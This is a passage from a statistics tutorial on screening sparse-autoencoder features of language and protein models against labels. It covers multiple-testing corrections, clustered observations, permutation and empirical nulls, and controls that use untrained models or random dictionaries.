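The probe does worse than a coin toss partly because of how Guo and colleagues scored it. It reads only the last position in the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, and they counted that as a wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all positions largely avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient-based estimate in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average. The last column of the table therefore understates how well probes can do, although on three of the four models the better probes were still wrong at least a third of the time.

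The strength of the screening evidence was also a poor guide to which feature mattered most. The feature with the strongest test statistic also had the largest response to a small steering push in only four of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with an average of 3.3 for picking at random. Ranking by gradient identified the right feature in all 28, though the gradients and the responses came from the same prompts. At pushes of five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient ranking was right in only five of the 28, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes.

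These are simple questions with known answers, and the results might differ when a model predicts a disease. Still, anyone who wants to claim that a model relies on a feature should intervene on it. With access to the model's weights, one backward pass per prompt (the step that computes gradients in training) gives a good first estimate of the intervention's effect.

### How 20,000 tests become several million

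The family of tests includes every test whose result could have become the reported finding. In the invented screen, the paper reports 20,000 tests, one for each feature. Suppose the researcher actually looked at four layers, with two dictionaries for each, because it wasn't obvious where the disease would show up. The researcher could reasonably define a patient by diagnosis code, by prescription or by a doctor's written assessment. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the researcher also had to decide how strongly a feature must respond for a token to count as active. Finally, the researcher had to pool the tokens of each note into one number, which could record whether any token is active, what share of them are, or whether the final one is.

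| Choice | Options tried | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Features in one dictionary | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Layers | 4 | 80,000 |
| Dictionaries per layer | 2 | 160,000 |
| Definitions of the label | 3 | 480,000 |
| Activation thresholds | 2 | 960,000 |
| Ways of pooling over tokens | 3 | 2,880,000 |

No single step looks excessive, but together they multiply the family by 144. The Bonferroni threshold falls from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to

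0.05 / 2,880,000 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁸

which is about a third of the threshold for a genome-wide study. The cut-off on |z| rises from 4.71 to 5.64, and the power to detect one of the invented screen's real features drops from 28% to 7%. About 50% more patients would restore it, which is a modest price for 144 times as many tests.

The problem is worse if the researcher doesn't count the tests. Suppose a researcher runs 18 versions of the test on one dictionary (three labels, two thresholds and three ways of pooling) and keeps every feature that passes p < 0.001 in at least one version. If the versions were independent, about 355 null features would pass, compared with 20 for a single version. In practice the versions are highly correlated, so fewer would pass, but the number could still be several times 20.

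The same correlation makes the Bonferroni threshold for 2.88 million tests too strict. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) proposes a better correction, which treats the different ways of analysing a dataset as a multiple-testing problem and judges the smallest p-value among them. The researcher shuffles the labels, as Dudbridge and Gusnanto did with genetic variants, but reruns every version of the analysis on each shuffle. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the one from the real data. The paper applies this to 48 ways of analysing whether oxygen levels around the time of brain surgery affect later complications. For a feature screen, each shuffle should move a patient's three labels together, because they are correlated too.

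The procedure works only if the researcher can list all the versions, including those they never ran. A researcher may plot a few features, notice that the last token separates patients from controls, and run only that version, though they would have run another if the plot had looked different. Because that choice depended on the labels, the p-value is too small even though the researcher ran 20,000 tests and reported all of them. Later choices can cause the same problem, such as dropping a hospital or retraining the dictionary after a disappointing result.

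This can happen without bad faith. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a brain-imaging study in which research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. The paper also shows how easily significant results appear when nobody counts the tests. It describes an experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights, which correlated each principal component of each layer with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some of these correlations passed p < 0.05 even though the network had learned nothing. The paper says these weak correlations are unlikely to survive a standard correction for multiple testing.

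Researchers also have to decide which tests belong to the same family. Guo and colleagues corrected within each task, so their 5% applies to one task at a time. That is reasonable if a reader cares about antonyms separately from arithmetic, but it would be a bad choice for a paper that screened eleven diseases and named only the one with hits in its title.

### What advance registration fixes

A researcher who fixes the model, layer, dictionary and statistic before seeing how the features relate to the labels has one version of the screen instead of 144, so the family is back to 20,000 tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this practice, called pre-registration, among the reforms psychologists and social scientists adopted after their replication crisis. A plan that specifies the layer and dictionary but not the activation threshold, the pooling or the rule for excluding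 patients still leaves a dozen or more versions open.

Guo and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate and the rule for success before computing the outcome for some of their analyses, and labelled the others post hoc. One planned criterion, for the effect of switching off a whole set of features, required interactions between features to account for most of what the gradient prediction missed in at least three of the four models. Only one model met it, and they reported the failure. They also chose a second dictionary for each model by a rule fixed in advance, which GPT-2's candidate failed because it reconstructed the model's activity too poorly. The comparison in which sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation was post hoc. They designed it after seeing the overall results but before running it. They released the plans with their code, which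 is useful, but a dated public record would let outsiders check the order of events.

Registration does not correct a poor choice of null hypothesis. A registered test of association will pick up the heart clinic's form as reliably as an unregistered one. Registration also does not correct bad p-values. If the plan treats ten notes from one patient as ten independent patients, the test will produce too many false hits, however early the researcher wrote the plan. And registration comes too late if the researcher chose layer 16 because it gave the best hits on the same patients last month.

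Registering a single layer can also commit a researcher to the wrong one. Someone who is unsure can register several and correct for the extra tests. Registering all four layers means 80,000 tests, which lowers the threshold to 6.25 × 10⁻⁷ and the power from 28% to 20%. That seems better than registering one layer that has, say, a 50% chance of being right.

### Dropping features before testing

Many features in a dictionary fire so rarely that they have little chance of producing a significant result, and dropping them reduces the number of tests to correct for. Similarly, *RNA-Seq workflow*, a guide to analysing gene activity, advises excluding barely active genes before correcting for multiple tests.

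A screen might compare 200 patients with 200 controls and record only whether each feature fires in a person's notes. Given the number of people a feature fires in, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would split them between the groups at least as unevenly as observed. If a feature fires in three people, all of them patients, the p-value is 0.25. Even a feature that fires only in patients must fire in at least 19 of them to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 tests. Dropping every feature that fires in fewer than 19 people therefore removes none that could have passed in the full screen.

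This is safe because the filter counts people without looking at who has the disease. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, give the general condition that passing the filter must not change the distribution of the test statistic for a feature with no real relation to the label. They tried filtering on 12,625 genes from 79 people with leukaemia, 37 of whom had a particular mutation. Removing the genes that varied least across all 79 people, ignoring the mutation, raised the number of discoveries by up to 50%, whereas removing half the genes at random cut the number of discoveries by about half.

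A filter that uses the label violates the condition. Suppose the researcher in the invented screen keeps the 1,000 features that differ most between patients and controls, tests them on the same data and corrects for 1,000 tests, which gives a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Any of the 19,900 null features that would pass this threshold will be among the 1,000, because the filter keeps the features with the largest differences. The expected number of false hits is 19,900 × 5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one, and the chance of at least one is 63% instead of 5%.

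A researcher worried about losing markers of a rare disease might keep any feature that is common in at least one of the two groups. Bourgon and colleagues examine the same rule for genes and show that it can produce excess false positives. A null feature that barely passes the rule often does so because it happened to fire more in one group, which also makes its test statistic large. Van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, state that for the correction to be unbiased, a filter must remove null genes with equal probability across the whole range of p-values. The filters that violated this condition most were tied to the hypothesis under test, such as a minimum difference between the groups.

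Ignoring the label is not always enough. Bourgon and colleagues describe a filter that sorts the samples into two clusters by overall gene activity and keeps the genes that differ between the clusters. If the disease affects many genes, the clusters will nearly match the true groups, so the filter will in effect be using the label. Clustering patients by their feature activations could cause the same problem.

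Filtering on a gene's overall variance is safe with an ordinary t-test if the data follow a normal distribution, but feature activations are mostly zeros and far from normal. A rank test, which uses only the order of the values, is safer because it assumes only that, for a null feature, any reshuffling of its values among the patients is equally likely. Treating several notes from one patient as separate values would violate that assumption, so the researcher should first combine them into one value.

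A safe filter can still throw away real features. In the invented screen, cutting the dictionary from 20,000 features to 5,000 relaxes the Bonferroni threshold to 10⁻⁵ and raises the power from 28% to 39%, but the researcher finds more real features only if at least 73 of the 100 survive the cut. Filtering is riskiest when the disease is rare. If only ten of 400 people have it, a feature that fires in all ten and in nobody else has a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, but a rule that drops features firing in under 5% of people would discard it.

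The cut-off is also a choice to fix in advance. *Covariate Adaptive False Discovery Rate Control with Applications to Omics-Wide Multiple Testing* (2019) reports a search for groups of gut bacteria that differ between the sexes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the false discovery rate, found 65 groups at a false discovery rate of 10%. It found 85 after groups present in fewer than 10% of people were removed, and 50 when the cut-off was 20%. A researcher who tried all three and reported the 85 would have made the family of tests three times as large.

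## Checking the p-values against a realistic null

Corrections for multiple testing assume that null features have uniform p-values, so that 0.1% of them fall below a threshold of 0.001. If 2% actually do, any correction will produce too many false hits because the p-values it starts from are too small. Feature screens easily violate this assumption, most often because researchers treat observations as independent when they aren't.

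### Observations that are not independent

A protein model produces activations for each amino acid, or residue, and a language model produces them for each token. A researcher with 50 proteins of 100 residues each has 5,000 values for every feature. Testing these as 5,000 independent observations would be a mistake, because residues in one protein share its fold and function, so their activations are similar. Similarly, tokens in one text share an author and a subject, proteins in one family share an ancestor, and cells from one donor share that person's genes and illnesses.

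Suppose the label applies to whole proteins, such as whether the protein is an enzyme. Each protein has m residues, a feature's activation has variance σ², and any two residues in the same protein have correlation ρ. The feature's average over one protein then has variance

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent residues it would be σ²/m. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. A test that ignores it makes z too large by a factor of its square root.

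With 100 residues per protein and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and its square root is 3.3. A feature with a z of 4.7 seems to reach the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 features, but its correct z is about 1.4, which gives a p-value of 0.15. If all 19,900 null features in the invented screen had this correlation, about 3,060 of them would pass the Bonferroni threshold instead of the expected 0.05. Even at ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1.99, and a threshold of p < 0.001 lets through about 390 null features instead of 20.

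Longer proteins don't help much. At ρ = 0.1, 100 residues from one protein carry as much information as 9.2 independent ones, and 1,000 residues as much as 9.9. The number cannot exceed 1/ρ, here 10, so the researcher needs more proteins. For labels that vary within a protein, such as whether a residue lines a binding pocket, the inflation also depends on how strongly the label clusters. In that case, ρ becomes roughly the product of the within-protein correlations of the feature and the label.

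Biologists ran into this problem when they began to measure gene activity in single cells. In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, researchers simulated cells from several biological replicates (separate animals or people) and randomly assigned the replicates to fake treatment and control groups, with no real difference between them. Tests that treated each cell as an observation still flagged hundreds of genes as differing.

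The simplest fix is to combine each donor's cells into a single value before testing, which biologists call pseudobulk. A mixed model instead keeps the cells separate and adds a term for differences between donors. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* found that both reduce false discoveries and that pseudobulk does better overall. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, reached the same conclusion after correcting and rerunning an earlier comparison. In a feature screen, pseudobulk means testing one value per patient or protein, such as the feature's average or maximum.

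The independent unit can be larger than a single passage or protein. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports on 600 SAE features, each selected for its strong association with a particular next token in Wikipedia text. For 118 of them, that token was the "send" in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the data used to choose the features, all in one article, and never in the data held out for the follow-up test. Splitting that article into 47 passages does not produce 47 independent pieces of evidence. Similarly, using one value per protein does not make the values independent if most of the proteins come from one family.

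### Shuffling the labels of whole units

The most direct check is to shuffle the labels and rerun the screen. After a shuffle, no feature has a real association with the label, so about 0.1% of features should pass p < 0.001 if the test is valid. This works only if the researcher shuffles labels between independent units, which here are whole proteins. With the design effect of 10.9, about 32% of features would pass after this shuffle, which would reveal that the test is invalid. Shuffling the labels of individual residues would break the link between residues that share a label, so about 0.1% would pass and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the test was valid.

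A label that varies within proteins needs a different shuffle. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) looks for the first layer at which a protein model's activity reveals which residues line a binding pocket. It builds its null distribution by shuffling the pocket labels within each protein and refitting the whole analysis each time, so each protein keeps its own proportion of pocket residues. Shuffling across proteins would change those proportions, which would make the null task easier than the real one and the threshold too low. However, residues with the same label may sit in runs along the chain, and a free shuffle breaks up those runs. Sliding the whole pattern of labels along the chain would keep them, so it is probably a safer null.

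Shuffling labels within groups also helps with confounding. If a researcher swaps labels only between patients at the same hospital, each hospital keeps its share of sick patients, so a feature that merely responds to a hospital's style of notes will look just as strong under the shuffled labels as under the real ones. However, a hospital where every patient has the disease contributes nothing to the test.

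The number of shuffles limits how small a permutation p-value can be. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Computing a separate p-value for each of 20,000 features would take about 400,000 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold. Recording only the most extreme feature in each shuffle, as Dudbridge and Gusnanto did with variants, avoids the need for so many. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recorded the largest difference in average activation between two groups of inputs, across all features. Over 200 shuffles this maximum averaged 1.43, with 95% of values between 0.60 and 3.34, compared with 31.55 in the unshuffled data.

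The feature with the largest difference ranked only 15th in the main analysis, which ordered features by z-score. The top-ranked feature had a difference of 11.87, still far above the range from the shuffled labels. The researchers used the raw difference because the z-scores were larger under random labels than under the real ones. They attributed this to reconstruction noise, which dominated the standard deviation they divided by. Anyone who finds this problem should choose a statistic before looking at the real labels again.

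It also helps to measure how often the full decision rule produces a detection on shuffled data. *One Mistake, Three Layers* tests each shuffle against a threshold built from all the others and reports how many shuffles produce a false detection. The same calculation takes little extra work for a feature screen, because the shuffles already exist.

### Quantile plots and the inflation factor

A researcher can also check the real results with a quantile plot, which plots the smallest of the 20,000 p-values against 1/20,000, the second smallest against 2/20,000, and so on, usually on a logarithmic scale. If all the features are null and the p-values are valid, the points lie along the diagonal. In the invented screen, they would leave it only among the smallest 1% or 2% of p-values, where the real features are. If the points leave the diagonal even among the large p-values, something is inflating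 the statistics of ordinary features.

Geneticists summarize the plot in one number, the genomic inflation factor:

λ = median(z²) / 0.455

The denominator is the median of z² when z is standard normal, so λ should be close to 1 when most variants are null. In the invented screen λ is 1.01, because 100 real features out of 20,000 hardly move the median. With the design effect of 10.9, λ would be about 11. Some geneticists divide every z by the square root of λ, a correction called genomic control.

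The inflation factor λ can be misleading for feature screens in two ways. If many features are truly related to the label, λ rises even though every p-value is correct. For example, if a quarter of the features are real, each with a signal of 4.13 standard errors as in the invented screen, λ is about 2.1, and dividing the z-scores by its square root would discard real hits. Rarely active features lower λ because their p-values can't be small. Thousands of them can pull λ below 1 and hide inflation among the other features, so it makes sense to filter them out before computing λ.

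Genomic control also applies one correction to every feature. A feature that responds to a document's topic stays active over long stretches, so its values are highly correlated, while a feature for a punctuation mark may have almost independent values. Dividing both features' test statistics by the same λ undercorrects the topic feature and overcorrects the punctuation feature. Aggregating to one value per document handles each feature's correlation separately, so it is the better first step, and λ can then be used to check whether any inflation remains.

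### The empirical null

Even with the right unit, the z statistics of null features may not follow a standard normal distribution. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) lists complex data structure, dependence among the test statistics and unobserved confounders as possible causes. Efron proposed estimating the null distribution from the data. If most statistics near zero come from null features, a normal curve fitted to the central peak of the histogram describes their distribution in this screen. This curve is called the empirical null, and its mean and standard deviation replace the standard normal's 0 and 1.

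*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) compares the standard normal curve with histograms from two studies of gene activity. The curve was too wide for an HIV study and too narrow for a breast cancer study, where using it would have produced too many hits. For the HIV data, *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) gives an empirical null with a mean of −0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.75. A gene with a z-score of 3.29 has an ordinary p-value of 0.001, but a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ under the empirical null. The choice of null matters a great deal for the final list of hits, as *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* also stresses.

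Shuffling labels would not have revealed this, because the null distribution from permutations of the HIV data was close to the standard normal. A shuffle shows how the statistics behave when the labels carry no information, but it also breaks any link between the labels and a hidden confounder. The two checks find different problems, so a researcher should run both.

The empirical null needs at least hundreds of tests, which a feature screen has, and it doesn't require them to be independent. Its weakness is the assumption about the central peak. If thousands of features have small but real relations to the label, the fitted curve widens to include them. The null hypothesis then changes from "unrelated to the label" to something like "no more related than a typical feature". The second null may be more useful in a very large sample, where nearly everything has some tiny association. But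 the researcher should say which null was used, since a feature can be null under one and not under the other.

### Comparing the screen with an untrained model

Even a valid p-value doesn't show that a feature's relation to the label depends on what the model learned, or that the SAE was needed to find it. To test these claims, researchers repeat the analysis with one part replaced.

| Control | What the researcher replaces | What a clear win over it rules out |
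|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | The model's weights, with random numbers | That the hits reflect only the words or residues in the input |
| Random dictionary | The feature directions, with random ones | That any large set of directions would do as well |
| Principal or independent components | The SAE, with a simpler method | That the SAE adds nothing |
| Matched features | The hit, with other features that are equally active | That any feature this active has the same effect |

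Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the first of these controls on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models, on versions with weights redrawn at random, and on the models before training. As a negative control, they gave the trained models random noise in place of each token's usual input vector. For 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of the feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature.

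In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks largely preserve sparse structure that text already has. They claim only that average explanation scores can't show whether SAEs learn anything from trained models.

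A hit in a screen can be statistically sound and still have little to do with what the model learned. A feature of an untrained network that fires on the word "diuretic" will correlate with heart failure, and the correlation will hold in next year's clinical notes. If the untrained model yields as many hits as the trained one, the researcher could probably have counted words instead. A similar risk exists for protein models, since Simon and Zou's random-weight control also had features that detected single amino acids.

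### Random dictionaries and simpler decompositions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random. Most of their experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random and trained the rest of the SAE. Another did the same with the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each direction move during training, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at least 0.8.

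One of their tests is a small feature screen. For a concept such as sentiment or programming language, they took the feature whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then measured how well it classified examples. The trained SAE scored 0.72 and the SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.69, while guessing would score 0.50. In another test, they edited the model's activity to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, while trying to leave other facts alone. The trained SAE scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73.

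These comparisons use the best baseline on each measure, and the soft-frozen baseline isn't very random. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves room for a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to it. That is a lot of learning, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fully random directions, the score for changing facts falls to about 0.56. The trained version also beat the baselines significantly in 21 of 30 comparisons on the classification test, across several layers, models and types of SAE. So trained dictionaries do better, but by less than many people would have guessed.

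Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high classification scores to dictionary size, since some of tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. The best-aligned of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction, including the one that separates positive from negative reviews. Although the alignment is luck, the resulting association is real and will hold in new data. A correction for multiple testing won't remove such a hit, and shouldn't, because the hit has the tested relation to the label. The control shows that a strong association is poor evidence that the dictionary has isolated a unit of the model itself.

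In tests on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features when some were much more common than others. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If an SAE hasn't learned a feature for a rare disease marker, screening its features can't find that marker, however good the p-values are.

Random controls have to go through the same search as the real features. Comparing the best of 20,000 features with one random direction is unfair, because the random direction had only one chance to score well. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, tested a direction fitted to data against two nulls: a random direction with the same typical geometry as the model's activity, and a direction refitted after shuffling the labels. The shuffled null was stricter, since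 it includes whatever the fitting procedure can produce from meaningless labels. The equivalent for a dictionary is to screen all of a random dictionary of the same size. In *RumiFold*, 1.1% of features in an untrained dictionary matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, compared with 13.7% in the trained one, so roughly one match in twelve might have appeared without training.

Principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible, take less compute than an SAE. They also require fewer tests, since a model with 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 principal components. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), the tenth principal component captured much the same pattern of signal quality and brightness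 as the SAE, though the SAE split it into separate features. Because two methods found the pattern, it is probably in the model and not an artefact of the SAE. A probe trained on the model's full activity also predicted errors in reconstructing a neutrino's direction very well, but no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for predicting them, so a screen of single features would have missed that information.

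Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. *ICA Lens* (2026) matched each independent component with the most similar direction in a public SAE and found only partial overlap, with many components weakly matched. Low overlap doesn't show which method is wrong or prove that an SAE finds more. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that only 189 of 82,525 features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, lined up with any of the 50 main axes of variation in their layer. With so few axes, little overlap was almost inevitable. A fairer comparison would run the same screen on the axes and count each method's true hits relative to its number of tests.

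### Matched features in the October 2026 study

Switching off a feature that fires often and strongly may disturb a model's output regardless of what the feature represents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* controls for this by comparing each selected feature with others that are equally active. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used one part of their text to train the SAEs, a second to link features to concepts, and a third to test the effects of interventions.

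The researchers took each feature's concept to be the next token most overrepresented after the feature fired. A feature passed the enrichment test if that token was more than four times as common after the feature fired as in the text overall. The researchers then tested four kinds of null feature on each of the four layers: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates scrambled, the same direction with heavy noise added, and a feature that almost never fired. All 16 failed the test.

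That result is weaker than it sounds. All 16 scored 1.2 or lower, far below the threshold of four, and the researchers themselves say the suite tests little. Even if the 16 had been independent draws from one population of null features, accepting none of them would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 17%. Between 605 and 1,453 features per layer passed the threshold, so a rate that high would matter. Shuffling the labels for the whole dictionary would have supplied thousands of nulls.

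The researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each layer, 600 in all. They excluded 191 because the concept was too rare in the third part of the text, and four more because no suitable control existed. For each of the other 405, they subtracted the feature's contribution from the model's activity and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the concept, compared with other tokens. They counted a feature as supported if the difference exceeded 1.96 standard errors. They matched each feature with three controls from the same layer that had similar firing rates and activation strengths but different concepts.

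Ablation supported 45% of the enriched features (95% confidence interval 29% to 58%) and 0.5% of the matched controls. The share of enriched features it supported varied from 24% in one layer to 58% in another. So enrichment provides information about a feature's effect that its activity level alone doesn't explain.

The exact numbers should be read with some caution because the researchers changed the analysis after seeing the first results. They fixed their plan on 1 September 2026, and the first run gave 46% for the selected features and 7% for the controls. Among other changes, they then redefined the concept as the next token instead of the current one, split the data three ways, added more controls and dropped features too rare to judge. Counting the dropped features as unsupported would lower the 45% to 31%. The gap between the selected features and the controls was large in both versions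 of the analysis.

### Are the other 55% false hits?

Of the 405 features, 222 (55%) failed the ablation test. Ablation tests the null hypothesis that a feature has no effect on the output, whereas enrichment tests the null hypothesis of no association. A feature can fail the ablation test and still have a real association, so the study doesn't show that 55% of SAE associations are false discoveries.

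The 222 might still be false hits as claims about the model's output, or the ablation test might have missed real effects. To measure its miss rate, the researchers applied the test to directions that should affect the concept, computed from the gradient of the concept's score. On the two layers of Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the enriched features. If it also detects 90% of real effects among the features, the true share would be about 44%, and most of the unsupported features would have no effect.

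But 90% is probably too high an estimate of the test's sensitivity, because the gradient directions should have unusually large effects and the test may miss weaker ones much more often. The positive controls worked poorly on the two layers of Pythia-410M. In one, the test detected only 7% of the gradient directions, although it supported 42% of the enriched features. That looks more like faulty controls than an insensitive test, but the test's sensitivity there remains unknown.

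The researchers also tried the opposite, activating each feature where it is normally inactive and checking whether the model became better at predicting the concept. This supported 65% of the features, including 100 of the 222 that failed ablation. Ablation can miss a feature if other features carry the same information, because the model loses little when one is removed. Activation doesn't have that problem, so ablation plausibly missed many of those 100. However, the activation test had no matched controls and wasn't in the original plan, so some of the 100 might have passed for reasons unrelated to the concept.

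Neither test supports the remaining 122 features (30%). Some may be associated with the concept without affecting the output, and others may have effects too small for either test to detect. It would help to plant modest effects of known size, comparable to those of typical features instead of the strongest directions available, and check how many the ablation test recovers.

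## Choosing a correction for thousands of tests

Even with valid p-values, the researcher has to decide how small a p-value must be to count as a hit. The common procedures set different cutoffs because they control different error rates and make different assumptions about how the features depend on one another.

### Bonferroni and Holm

With m tests and an acceptable FWER of α, the Bonferroni threshold is α/m, so each null feature has at most an α/m chance of becoming a hit. The chance of at least one false hit can't exceed the sum of those chances, which is at most α. This holds however the features are correlated. The drawback is that 100 copies of one feature count as 100 tests, which makes the threshold stricter than it needs to be.

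Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer hits:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its line. Every feature before it is a hit.

To see why this works, suppose m₀ of the features are null. When the researcher reaches the first null feature in the sorted list, at least m₀ features remain, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false hit therefore requires one of the m₀ null p-values to be below α/m₀, which happens with probability at most α.

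Holm's correction suits a paper that will present each feature as established. In a large screen with few real features, it is barely less strict than Bonferroni. After 28 hits in the invented screen, the significance threshold has risen only from 0.05/20,000 to 0.05/19,972.

### Benjamini–Hochberg by hand

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual choice for a list of candidates. It controls the FDR at a target q:

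1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with i × q/m.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its line. That feature and every feature before it are hits.

Here are ten invented p-values with the lines for a 5% FWER and a 10% FDR. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, explained below, is a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg.

| Rank | p-value | Holm line | Benjamini–Yekutieli line | Benjamini–Hochberg line |
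|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0034 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.0063 | 0.0102 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.0071 | 0.0137 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.0083 | 0.0171 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.068 | 0.0100 | 0.0205 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.0125 | 0.0239 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.0167 | 0.0273 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.0250 | 0.0307 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.0500 | 0.0341 | 0.10 |

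The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for every feature, so only the first feature passes. Under Holm, the second also passes. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, five features pass, including the fourth, even though its p-value is above its own threshold.

This happens because the lines are based on an estimate of the share of hits that are false. Accepting every p-value up to t in m tests gives at most m × t false hits on average, so the estimated FDR is m × t divided by the number of hits. Stopping at the fourth feature gives 10 × 0.043 / 4, or 10.8%. Including the fifth gives 10 × 0.046 / 5, or 9.2%, so the longer list has the lower estimate.

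In the invented screen of 20,000 features, the same estimate reaches 10% at a threshold of about p = 0.0004. The cut-off on |z| is then 3.54 and the power is 72%, so the researcher gets about 80 hits, 72 true and 8 false.

The guarantee covers the whole list, and it can fail badly for the part the researcher cares about. Suppose 900 of the null features in the invented screen were instead trivially related to the label, because they fire on the name of the disease or its standard drugs. These would all be hits, and the longer list would raise the threshold to about 0.0055. The full list would still have an FDR below 10%, but after the researcher sets aside the 900 obvious hits, about 91 true hits and 104 false ones would remain. It is better to remove obvious features before the screen, using a rule that doesn't use the labels.

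### When null features move together

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. It also holds under a form of positive dependence, in which a large statistic for one null feature never makes large statistics for the others less likely. A feature screen may not satisfy this condition. In an SAE that allows only 64 active features at a time, one feature can displace another, and two-sided tests of correlated features generally violate the condition too. Statisticians have found it hard to construct realistic cases in which the FDR rises far above its target, so violating the condition is probably not the main danger.

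A bigger concern is that the FDR is an average over repeated screens, and a researcher runs only one. Suppose the 19,900 null features in the invented screen form 199 groups of 100 identical copies, while the 100 real features remain independent. In about 84% of such screens, no null group has a small enough p-value, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% gives about 71 hits, all of them true. In the other 16%, at least one whole group passes, which adds 100 or more false hits to about 79 true ones, so over half of the list is false. The false share of the list, averaged over all these screens, is still about 10%.

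Real dictionaries don't contain groups of 100 exact copies, so this is an extreme case, but features that all respond to one hospital's template could behave similarly. A researcher can check whether false hits occur singly or in groups by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure.

### Benjamini–Yekutieli and Storey's q-value

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any dependence. The researcher runs Benjamini–Hochberg with the target divided by

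1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For ten tests this sum is 2.9, and the procedure accepts only two of the features in the table above. For 20,000 tests it is 10.5, so a 10% target becomes 0.95%. The invented screen then gives about 46 hits, of which fewer than one on average is false. This is about 1% rather than the 10% the researcher asked for, and the extra protection means fewer hits. The procedure also controls only the average share of false hits, so a list with a high share is less likely but still possible.

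The statistician De Heide describes new versions of Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli based on a general principle called e-closure. They keep the same error guarantee and never find fewer hits than the originals. On some real datasets they found many more.

Storey's method starts from the opposite concern, that Benjamini–Hochberg is too strict when many features are real. With a target of q, Benjamini–Hochberg achieves an FDR of about π₀q on independent tests, where π₀ is the share of features that are null. Storey's method estimates π₀ and uses up the slack:

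1. Count the p-values above 0.5. About half of all null features should be there, and very few real ones.
2. Divide the count by 0.5 × m to estimate π₀.
3. Run Benjamini–Hochberg with a target of q/π₀.

In the ten-feature example, two p-values exceed 0.5, so the estimate of π₀ is 2/5, or 0.4. The target becomes 25%, and the sixth feature becomes a hit. An estimate from two p-values is very unreliable, and the method is meant for thousands of tests. A feature's q-value is the smallest FDR target at which it would be a hit, so readers can apply their own target to a published list of q-values.

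This method gains almost nothing in the invented screen, because π₀ is 0.995. If a quarter of the features were truly associated with the label, the method would raise a 10% target to 13.3%. It is therefore useful for a label that affects much of the dictionary, such as the sentiment of a text, but helps little with a rare disease.

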